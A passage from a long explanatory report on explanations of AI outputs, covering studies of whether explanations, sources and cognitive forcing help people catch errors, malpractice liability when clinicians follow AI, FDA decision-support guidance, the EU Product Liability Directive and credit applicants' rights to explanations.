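Without an explanation or sources, people agreed with the model's wrong answers more often than with its right ones, probably because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Adding an explanation raised agreement with both. Adding sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. With sources, participants took about 11 seconds longer when the answer was right and 30 seconds longer when it was wrong. When an explanation accompanied the sources, most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers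 disappeared.

Participants opened a source in only 22% to 28% of the tasks that offered one. If the whole ten-point fall in agreement with Theta's wrong answers came from the people who did, their agreement must have fallen by about 36 points. This is possible, and 45 participants wrote that they had departed from Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it. But links also raised participants' average confidence in their own answers when Theta was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. The experiment used real and relevant sources, whereas Kim and colleagues cite research in which commercial products gave inaccurate or invented ones.

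Some explanations contradicted themselves. Theta wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Brazil, but its explanation put the country's population at 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. Participants accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. A reader can notice a contradiction without looking anything up, but a consistent explanation doesn't prove that an answer is right. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so the questions may also have differed in other ways.

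In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) made checking easier by putting the evidence in the same window as the output. Each of the 208 participants assessed an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and could open the two documents behind each verdict. Some also received written reasons for the verdict, others were told why the AI was certain or uncertain, and the rest received no explanation beyond the verdict and a certainty score. Participants then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research.

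Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful information, whether the AI was right or wrong. They used the documents less when they had a written explanation, but returned to them when the explanation seemed inadequate. People who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, while those who trusted it less tended to use the documents. The explanation may therefore have replaced the evidence mainly for people least inclined to doubt the AI. Because everyone could open the documents, the experiment cannot show how much access to them improved decisions.

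In an early trial of this experiment, participants often focused on the documents and ignored the AI. To make them engage with the AI, the researchers changed the question and limited participants to five minutes per claim. People may have little need for the AI's verdict when the evidence is short and answers the question.

Asking a language model a follow-up question provides no independent evidence that its answer is correct, though it may feel like a check. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks and keystrokes of 77 people who used a language model for a quiz, a summary and a travel plan. The researchers had planted false information in the model's answers. People who accepted more of it often copied whole passages and did not read the task carefully at the start. Some hesitated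 and asked follow-up questions but still accepted the false information.

### Measuring whether a justification exposes errors

Zhu and colleagues developed a score for error verifiability, which is how well a justification helps readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They sort answers into four groups, according to whether the answer is right and whether a rater judges it correctly before seeing the justification. The score is the share of answers that raters judge correctly with the justification, averaged over the four groups. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts all its answers will judge 90% of them correctly. That rater still scores only 0.5, the same as for guessing, because they judge every answer correctly in the two groups where the model is right and none in the two where it is wrong.

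Nineteen students also judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the justification. With 152 judgements in each condition, the gap is about four judgements, which is too small to show that the justifications did harm, but there is no sign that they helped.

For larger comparisons, Zhu and colleagues used language models as raters, whose judgements agreed moderately with the students'. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the more accurate models tended to get lower scores, mainly because raters were worse at judging those models' wrong answers. This may be partly because strong models make most of their mistakes on hard questions, where errors are difficult to spot anyway, although the score partly adjusts for this.

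The scores improved when the researchers added information that the original justifications lacked, but not when they only rewrote the justifications in a different style. For mathematics, they compared the solution with alternatives and pointed out inconsistencies. For factual questions, they added the results of external fact-checking. This supports Fok and Weld's argument, because rewording alone gave raters nothing new to check an answer against.

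### Making people think before they accept

Designers can also try to make people think harder about the explanations they already have. Psychologists call this approach cognitive forcing, and doctors use it in the form of checklists and diagnostic time-outs. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three kinds of cognitive forcing with 199 participants, who looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. In one version, participants made their own choice before they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation. In another, they had to wait 30 seconds to see them, and in the third, they saw them only if they clicked a button. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals.

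The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to replace. The last row follows approximately from the other two.

| Meals | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI right | 40% | 72% | 67% |

When the AI was wrong about a meal, forcing more than tripled the share of correct choices, an effect of 0.66 standard deviations. Participants followed the AI's wrong suggestion 48% of the time, down from 64%, an effect of 0.36. But people working without AI still did much better on these meals. Overall accuracy barely changed, so forcing must also have made people somewhat less accurate when the AI was right. Vasconcelos and colleagues likewise report that forcing reduced reliance on correct suggestions.

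Whether this trade is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A hospital might accept a few more rejections of correct outputs in order to catch a dangerous error. A 30-second wait on each of 100 X-rays would also add up to 50 minutes, and a doctor could spend that time thinking about something else. Forcing slows thoughtless acceptance without making the explanation easier to check.

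Participants also found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A hospital that chose its software by staff satisfaction could therefore end up with the design under which staff catch fewer errors. The benefit was also uneven. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of people who found both the right ingredient and its best replacement from 2% to 11% among those who enjoy demanding mental work. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could have been due to chance.

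Making people decide first did not work significantly better or worse than the other two versions, and it made little difference to accuracy in Xu and colleagues' experiments either. People who decide first do the whole task every time, so the AI saves them no work. But their disagreements with the AI show which cases deserve a second look, although errors that both make will still go unnoticed.

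### Evidence for and against, and statements of uncertainty

Software could also present the evidence for and against each possible answer without recommending any of them. A doctor would see which signs fit pneumonia and which fit heart failure, and weigh them herself. Fok and Weld think this may stop people from settling on one answer too early, but they did not test it. They warn that methods that demand more thought can make decisions slower and more tiring. Without a recommendation, people also lose the benefit of following the AI when it would have been right and they are wrong.

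Users need much less time to read a statement of uncertainty, which is only a number or a phrase. In principle, it can direct their checking to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose the program from the earlier illustration makes 10 errors in 100 cases and marks 20 of its outputs as uncertain, including 8 of the errors. The error rate among the marked outputs is 40%, and checking one gains 20 minutes on average, so even the eight-minute check is worthwhile. Among the other 80, the error rate is 2.5% and a check gains 1.25 minutes on average, so the user skips it and accepts the two remaining errors.

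Warning people that a program is uncertain helps them catch errors only if the program is less certain when it is wrong and people respond to the warning. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, some participants saw a confidence percentage whenever the AI was uncertain, but they did not do significantly better than those who saw the explanation alone. Zhu and colleagues found that adding well-calibrated statements of confidence to justifications did not help raters catch errors either. According to Kim and colleagues' summary of earlier research on language models, some ways of expressing uncertainty help and others do not.

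There is less evidence that general warnings work. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, review a study in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students followed its diagnostic advice. In another study, an intervention about sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements. Becoming sceptical, checking an answer and changing a decision are separate steps, and most of the studies they review measure only whether people relied on the answer. They consider it more promising to tell users where a system tends to fail, which helped people detect errors in three kinds of task. A notice for the chest X-ray program in Singapore might warn doctors that the program does not compare a new film with the patient's earlier ones, so that they know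 to do this themselves.

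## Who is liable when a clinician follows an explained recommendation?

When a doctor accepts a program's output without checking it and the patient is harmed, a court may have to decide whether the doctor was negligent. AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports on an analysis of nearly 400,000 malpractice cases, in which 71.3% of radiology claims involved a diagnostic error, compared with 27.6% in other specialties. The average payment in radiology cases between 2010 and 2025 was about $344,000.

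### One missed tumour, three possible defendants

If a program and a radiologist both miss a small tumour on a patient's chest X-ray, and a year later the cancer has spread, the patient can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the developer. He has to prove something different against each.

To win a malpractice claim against the radiologist in either the United States or Germany, the patient must prove that she owed him a duty of care, that she breached it and that the breach caused his injury (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026, *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*). Whether she breached it depends on the standard of care. Courts traditionally asked what other physicians normally do, but have moved towards asking what a competent physician would reasonably have done in the same circumstances. Overlooking a tumour is therefore not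 automatically a breach, because careful radiologists also overlook some. To prove causation, the patient must show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped him.

A hospital is usually liable for the negligence of the doctors it employs. The patient can also accuse the hospital of its own mistakes, such as buying a program that nobody had tested on similar patients or setting the program's threshold too high. It may be hard to establish who was responsible for these choices. Agyei uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases in which nobody is clearly responsible for buying, validating or monitoring clinical AI, even though existing law applies to it.

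A patient suing the developer generally has to show that the program was defective or that the developer was careless. One wrong output proves neither, because the Singapore program missed some abnormal films even in the clinic's own test and so can miss a tumour while performing as expected. The patient must also show that the radiologist would have found the tumour if the program had flagged it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of the legal literature, considers causation especially hard to establish when nobody can follow how the system reached its output. A 2020 article on the United Kingdom and Ireland, *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, found that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers liable.

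Suppose instead that the program marked the tumour on a heat map, and the radiologist mistook the marked area for a rib crossing a blood vessel. The patient has almost no claim against the developer, because the program was right, but he has a much stronger claim against the radiologist.

### A recorded explanation as evidence

A recorded explanation can help a doctor who followed a wrong recommendation, because it shows what information she had. If the program reported pneumonia and marked a white patch that an expert witness agrees looks like pneumonia, she can argue that a reasonable colleague would have relied on it too. Whether the explanation is faithful hardly matters here, because the court is judging her conduct and she could not have known that the program had reacted to something else.

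The same record can damage her defence if it contains a sign that something was wrong, such as a heat map that highlighted the bones in a case of suspected pneumonia. But the standard of care depends on what other competent doctors would do, and in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, such heat maps did not clearly help clinicians resist biased predictions. Her lawyer could cite that experiment as evidence that reasonable doctors miss such signs.

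A doctor is probably most exposed to liability when she rejected a stored explanation that was right. Hindsight bias could be one reason. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who says that once somebody has pointed out an abnormality, lay jurors can see it too and struggle to accept that a trained specialist could excusably miss it. In an ordinary trial, the patient's expert points it out years later, but a stored heat map shows that the radiologist was shown the exact spot on the day she read the scan.

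Jurors see the map for this film but not the many others that marked nothing important. The Singapore program, for example, flags many normal films. A radiologist who ordered a scan after every warning would expose many healthy people to radiation and worry. She therefore has to reject some warnings, and will occasionally reject a correct one. To judge her fairly, a court needs to know what the program marked on this film and how often its warnings are false. A short note explaining why she disagreed would also help her by showing that she considered the warning.

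### What mock jurors decided

Few medical AI cases have reached a verdict, so researchers have asked members of the public to judge hypothetical ones. For *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) recruited a nationally representative sample of 2,000 US adults. Each participant read about a physician treating a woman for ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg. The physician accepted or rejected the advice, and the patient was harmed in every version.

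Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. A higher rating suggests a lower risk of liability. Tobia and colleagues analysed 1,356 responses after excluding some participants, mostly for failing comprehension checks. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 with 1,202 US and 1,358 German adults. The table groups the average ratings by the treatment the patient received.

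| Dose given | Did the AI recommend it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 |

In 2020, participants rated a dose 1.22 points more reasonable when the AI agreed with it, whichever dose it was, but only 0.68 points more reasonable when it was the standard dose. They thought it more reasonable to give five times the standard dose on the AI's advice than to give the standard dose against it. Many legal scholars had expected the opposite. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports their argument that doctors are safest using AI to confirm what they would have done anyway, because the law protects doctors who follow the standard of care.

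Tacconelli and colleagues describe their US results as a replication. The pattern is the same, but the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points, about a third as much as before. The standard dose added 0.29. Accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice no longer differed significantly. The wording of the question had also changed slightly, so the smaller effect does not prove that Americans trust medical AI less than they did. Among German adults, the standard dose mattered more than the AI's agreement.

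In Germany, though, a court-appointed medical expert's opinion often decides a malpractice case. Tacconelli and colleagues therefore also tested 248 physicians at four German university hospitals, who judged the fictional doctor more leniently than the public did. The physicians rated accepting standard advice at 6.03 and rejecting it at 5.31. Whether the dose itself was standard had no statistically significant effect on their ratings.

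In a study published in NEJM AI, Michael Bernstein and colleagues had more than 1,300 people read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or an abnormality in a patient's chest (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). In one version, the radiologist used no AI. In the others, the AI had either found the problem or missed it too, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient in the brain case.

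| What participants read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and participants knew how often it misses | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | almost 75% |

The error rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of cases classed as normal that are in fact abnormal. Learning this rate may have reminded participants that some abnormalities are hard for anyone to find. Bernstein thinks people otherwise tend to treat AI as magic. The result also suggests that a hospital can defend its radiologists better if it records its program's error rates than if it records only heat maps.

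*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a follow-up experiment with 282 people, in which the AI always flagged the bleed and the radiologist always rejected the warning. The share of participants who found that she had failed in her duty of care was 74.7% when she read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, and 52.9% when she read it first without the AI and then again with it. The extra reading takes time, and in Xu and colleagues' experiments, deciding before seeing the AI's answer barely affected accuracy. A hospital that requires two readings might therefore protect its radiologists from liability without making patients safer. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether a second reading also reduces liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

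All of these results give doctors a reason to agree with the program. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you". He expects this to lead to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. The incentive also weakens human review, since a reviewer is useful only if she is willing to overrule the program.

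None of these experiments varied the explanation. The ovarian cancer system recommended a dose, and the radiology studies varied the AI's finding, its error rate and the order of reading. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) tested whether an explanation affects blame, but in a hiring case. Participants rated how much blame an AI system, its developer and the company using it deserved after the system decided not to hire an applicant. Explaining the decision made no difference to the blame any of them received. This finding may not carry over to malpractice, because a heat map that marks the tumour a radiologist missed is much more specific evidence against her. The arguments about how a recorded explanation would affect a doctor's case remain untested.

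Mock jurors also decide alone after reading a short text, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and discuss the case. But most malpractice cases end in a settlement that depends partly on what both sides expect a jury to do. If hospitals and insurers believe that disagreeing with AI is legally risky, doctors will feel pressure to follow it long before a court confirms that risk.

### What counts as independent review in the United States

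US device law gives explanations a more direct role. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device, but a law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA (2026) sets out its interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, a non-binding guidance document that it revised on 6 January and corrected on 29 January. To stay outside device regulation, software must meet four criteria:

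1. It does not process or analyse a medical image, or a signal or pattern from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, laboratory results or guidelines.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional, not to a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

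A program that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion, so it is a device no matter how good its heat maps are. The fourth criterion matters for software that works from written records, such as a program that suggests antibiotics based on a patient's symptoms and earlier treatment.

FDA recommends that developers of such software identify the information it uses and describe in plain language how they built and tested it, including which patients the data came from. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient, such as missing values. These recommendations apply however complex the software is, even if its method is a trade secret. FDA excludes urgent decisions because the professional would not have time to do a review and people are more likely to over-rely on automated suggestions under time pressure. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical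 Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA had previously discussed urgency under the third criterion as well. According to Covington, moving it to the fourth leaves the overall approach the same, and FDA still has not defined when a decision is time-critical.

One example in the guidance is a program that recommends follow-up after a mammogram, based on the patient's records and the radiologist's report. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and doctors have enough time to consider its advice. It still fails the fourth criterion, partly because it does not tell the doctor which information it uses, which key variables influenced the recommendation, or enough about the data behind the program.

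Nobody can usefully review the basis of a neural network's recommendation by following the calculation. FDA evidently does not expect this, because it lists AI among the methods that a developer may describe in general terms. Its mention of key variables suggests a feature attribution. But the main reason in a feature attribution can change with the reference person, as it did for the refused loan applicant. In discussing the criterion, FDA also does not ask developers to show that the variables they list actually drove the output, so a doctor could be reviewing the wrong basis.

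Independent review makes more sense if it means verification. The doctor would check whether the same records and guidelines support the recommendation, whatever the network computed. This fits FDA's insistence on enough time for review, and it works well when the software matches a patient to a published guideline that the doctor can read. It works less well when a network has found, in thousands of records, a pattern that no guideline describes. In that case the doctor can check that the inputs are correct and that the developer tested the software on similar patients, but she cannot confirm the recommendation itself without already knowing the answer.

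The criterion also concerns what the software is intended to enable, not what doctors do with it, so software could satisfy it even if most doctors accepted recommendations without reading the basis for them. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people opened a source in only about a quarter of the tasks that offered one. If a recommendation harmed a patient, his lawyer could argue that the doctor had its basis on her screen and ignored it. The developer would have avoided device regulation on the assumption that she would read it.

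### Blame without control

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap. He thought it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it. Neither the developer nor the user of a learning machine can foresee everything it will do after training, so it may be unjust to blame anyone for the harm it causes. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of what they do.

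In 2019, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described nearly the opposite problem, which she called a "moral crumple zone." A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over an automated system takes the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447.

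Elish's account fits malpractice better, because a doctor has signed the report and there is a well-established way to sue her. She did not train the network and may not have chosen the threshold or had time for an independent reading. An explanation can add to the blame by making her control look greater than it was. If the heat map was on her screen, she seems to have had everything she needed to catch the error. *Blaming Humans and Machines* cites scholars who suspected that explanations would make people see humans as the ones to blame, although its own experiment did not support this.

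Some evidence suggests that blame moves in the way Elish describes. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided fault among a victim, the organisation deploying an AI system, its user and the system itself. A third assigned some of the fault to the AI. When they learned that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, they had to divide the fault again. They often reassigned the AI's share to the user and even to the victim, although they could have assigned it to the organisation.

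A common reply to both Matthias and Elish is that professionals have always been responsible for their use of tools they don't fully understand. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works, and few could explain the physics of an MRI scanner. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* collects arguments on both sides. Some ethicists hold that a doctor who must justify her judgement needs access to the factors behind the system's output. Others reply that accuracy is enough for responsible use, because in everyday practice an explanation is sufficient if it justifies acting.

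The comparison with aspirin is a fairly good answer to Matthias. A doctor can be responsible for deciding to rely on a tool without being able to predict each result, and the test in malpractice law is only whether that decision was reasonable. The comparison is a weaker answer to Elish. A doctor who prescribes a drug knows its common side effects and who should not take it, and if a batch is contaminated, the patient can sue the manufacturer. With AI, she may not know which patients the program tends to get wrong, and the patient's claim against the developer may be too hard to prove. Holding her responsible is fair to the extent that she has such information and others are held responsible for their part. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it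 with the manufacturer.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes claims against manufacturers easier. Manufacturers are liable for harm from defective products regardless of fault (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025, *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*). The directive expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. A patient therefore doesn't have to prove that the developer was careless, but must still prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them.

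A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. An overlooked tumour does not by itself establish a defect or negligence. The patient's case would be stronger if the program missed far more small tumours than its documentation stated, or if an update had made it worse at detecting tumours.

The developer may be the only one who knows this, so the directive lets the court order it to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets, once the patient has presented enough facts to make his claim plausible. The evidence could include the software version, test results for small tumours and similar complaints from other hospitals. It would help the patient even if the program had classed his film as normal and left no heat map. If the developer fails to disclose this evidence when ordered, the court presumes that the product was defective.

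Even with these documents, the patient may be unable to prove his case, because he cannot show how millions of weights produced one low score. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, he only needs to show that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The court then presumes it unless the developer rebuts the presumption. The patient therefore does not lose, as he would under ordinary rules, just because he cannot explain the output. A developer that cannot explain it either may be unable to rebut the presumption, although test results would often help it more than an explanation of a single output.

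The directive also limits how much of the blame for a system's failure falls on the clinician. The developer must fully compensate the patient for harm caused by a defect, even if a third party, such as the radiologist, contributed to that harm by making a mistake. National law determines whether the developer can then recover part of the money from her. Malpractice claims against doctors continue as before, and a patient may still find it simpler to sue the radiologist who signed his report than a software company in another country.

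All 27 member states have to put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In June 2026, only about a third had published draft bills, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies, so in a country that misses the deadline, a patient may have to sue under the old law, which left it uncertain whether software was a product. The new rules also cover only products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports that the EU corrected this date in the original text. Many programs that hospitals use today came onto the market earlier, so claims about them will generally fall under the old rules.

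## What must a lender tell a refused applicant?

An applicant who is refused credit usually needs to know why before deciding whether to correct her file, change her finances and reapply, or object. By contrast, a patient suing under the EU's new liability rules can sometimes win without finding out how a program reached its output. EU and US law both entitle the applicant to an explanation. The EU right comes mainly from data protection law, and the US right comes from a law against discrimination in lending.

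### A refusal that contradicted the score

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer, called CK in the court documents, complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which describes it in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

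The company had sent CK a score and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It argued that it did not have to say more because its method was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this information was not enough. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done its duty, although the company had supplied nothing new. CK sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court noticed that the information she had received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found that she could not be relied on to pay €10 a month.

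The Vienna court appointed an expert to list what the company would have to disclose. The list included CK's personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the company had assigned her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data earned the same value. The expert also wanted the scores the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's.

Those other scores would help CK verify the formula. She could use it to recalculate her own score from her own values, but a company could invent a formula that produces the right number for one person. Inventing one that also reproduced many other people's scores would be much harder. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether EU law entitles an applicant to information that she can check in this way.

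### When a score counts as a decision

CK relied on Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people obtain the personal data an organisation holds about them. For automated decisions, Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

Article 22 covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision.

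In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU rejected the argument that a credit agency decides nothing because it only supplies a number. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, implement or terminate a contract. Without this rule, the agency could reply that it had refused nobody, and the lender could reply that it did not know how the agency had calculated the score.

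The rule still leaves a gap when a loan officer weighs a score against payslips and an interview. The officer may then not be drawing strongly on the score, and the applicant may have no right under Article 15(1)(h) to learn how the agency calculated it. Her right depends on how the lender's staff use scores, which she cannot observe.

### What the Court required

In February 2025, the CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible, and it must allow CK to understand which of her personal data the company used. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

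Under the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough by itself, because an ordinary person could not readily understand either. The CJEU also cited EU guidelines that do not necessarily require a company to disclose the full algorithm. Much of the Vienna expert's list therefore goes beyond what the company has to send CK. That information would have been more useful to a reviewer than to most applicants.

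The CJEU said it might be enough, for example, to tell the applicant to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and the CJEU left the Vienna court to decide whether one would suffice. It did not specify which data the company should vary or how many alternatives it should describe, so the company can choose, as the lender can in the worked credit example.

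The expert listed CK's date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind her score. A counterfactual explanation might therefore be that she would have got the contract if she had been older or had lived elsewhere. This would be of little use as advice, but it might give her grounds to object.

The CJEU ruled that if the company had not given CK the credit profile it had prepared for the phone operator, she could obtain it under her right of access to her data. If that profile differed from the score the company had sent her, the company also had to explain the difference, and telling her that her data had equal weight was not enough.

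The company also could not withhold information simply by claiming a trade secret. It had to give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which would weigh the competing interests and decide how much CK could see. Austrian law generally denied access when disclosure would reveal a business secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion.

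### Can the applicant verify the answer?

CK gained some means of verification, since she can check the input data for mistakes and compare the profile the phone operator received with the information she received. The company must explain what it actually did, so a plausible but false explanation would be unlawful.

But the CJEU did not give CK the formula or the other people's scores, so she could not test the explanation herself. A data protection authority or a court has to do it for her. The authority can demand all the information it needs, and the court can examine material that the company considers secret, but either first needs a reason to look. In CK's case, the reason was that her score was inconsistent with the refusal. If the company had sent her a low score and an equally false account of how it arose, perhaps nobody would have noticed.

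In *Institutionalizing Explainability in Credit Scoring*, Bauer, Franke and colleagues (2026) criticise current rules for leaving unclear what counts as a sufficient explanation, how anyone can verify its fidelity, and how to stop lenders from choosing a convenient explanation when several are possible. They favour an institutional solution over a purely technical one. Franke (2025) had already proposed an intermediary between consumers and scoring companies. This intermediary could compare a formula with thousands of scores without showing any applicant other people's data.

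### The Consumer Credit Directive

From 20 November 2026, the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a separate right to an explanation. Member states had until November 2025 to put it into national law, according to the software company CreditOnline. Under Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment of her creditworthiness. This must include the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance, and its effects on the decision.

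This right applies whenever the assessment involves automated processing of personal data. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, points out that this condition is much easier to meet than the GDPR's. A bank that calculates a score and leaves the final decision to a loan officer will have to explain the assessment, however much weight the officer gave the score. Górski also concludes that the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU's AI Act does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide such a right.

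The directive also limits the information that lenders may use. Lenders must base their assessments on relevant and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. This rule would make a score based on address and sex hard to defend. But it may not have helped CK, because an ordinary phone contract is not necessarily a credit agreement.

The United Kingdom has moved in the other direction. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) criticizes its Data (Use and Access) Act for removing a critical protection just as algorithmic credit decisions become more complex, and recommends protections similar to those in the EU directive.

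Courts have disagreed about what the "logic" of a credit score includes. Górski cites decisions by the Amsterdam Court of Appeal and the Austrian Federal Administrative Court, which considered it enough to disclose how much weight each factor has across all cases. The CJEU's Advocate General, who advises its judges, argued in the SCHUFA case that an applicant should also learn the reasons for her own result. Those reasons can differ considerably from the overall weights. In Górski's example, income has half the weight overall, but credit history decides one applicant's case.

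The first view has been hard to maintain since *Dun & Bradstreet*, in which the CJEU referred to a right to an explanation of the result as well as the mechanism. The directive uses language similar to the GDPR's, so courts will probably interpret the two the same way.

### Górski's "regulatory fiction"

Górski argues that a lender can satisfy rules like these and still tell the applicant nothing she can use. He calls formal compliance with a transparency duty a regulatory fiction when it has no practical effect. He mainly criticizes technical explanations such as weights, formulas and the output of LIME or SHAP, which developers mostly use to improve their models. In earlier studies he cites, lawyers who saw such explanations did not know how to interpret them, and tax lawyers found them completely unlike the arguments they normally work with. These studies did not test borrowers, but borrowers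 are unlikely to find the explanations easier to understand.

Górski also wants lenders to justify their decisions. He draws on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody reached a conclusion, and the context of justification, which is how they support it. A judge has to give reasons based on the facts and the law, but nobody expects her to report her mood or the firing of her neurons. A Polish court that relies on an expert witness cannot simply write that the expert has decided the case, and Górski thinks a bank using an outside agency's score should have to meet a similar standard. The bank would set out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal.

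A lender's stated reasons generally constrain it less than a judge's do. A higher court can overturn a judgment if the stated reasons do not support it, so those reasons constrain the judge even if something else influenced her. A lender generally has no duty to lend, which leaves much less to test its reasons against. It could refuse someone because of her address and justify the refusal in a well-argued letter about her income. Górski reads the law as including a technical explanation alongside the justification, and the applicant needs both, because a justification alone would not reveal that the address had decided the case.

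Górski also suggests that a language model could write the justification from the applicant's file and the output of an explanation method. He acknowledges that language models sometimes present false information as fact, and is working to add logical rules that express expert knowledge of the scoring system. Such rules might prevent false statements about the file, but would not by themselves prevent a letter from omitting the fact that led to the refusal.

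### Adverse action notices in the United States

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit, or makes certain unfavourable changes to existing credit, must send the customer an adverse action notice stating its principal reasons. The requirement dates from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Regulation B implements. Lenders usually give the reasons as reason codes, short standard phrases such as "too many recent applications for credit". The reasons must be specific, so a statement like "your score was too low" is not enough (Terms.Law, *Automated decision-making and explainability*, 2025).

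According to Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Congress wanted the duty to explain refusals to discourage lenders from discriminating and to help applicants correct errors or improve their next application. Both aims require faithful reasons. Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. But the lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so she may read "length of credit history" without learning how long a history she would have needed.

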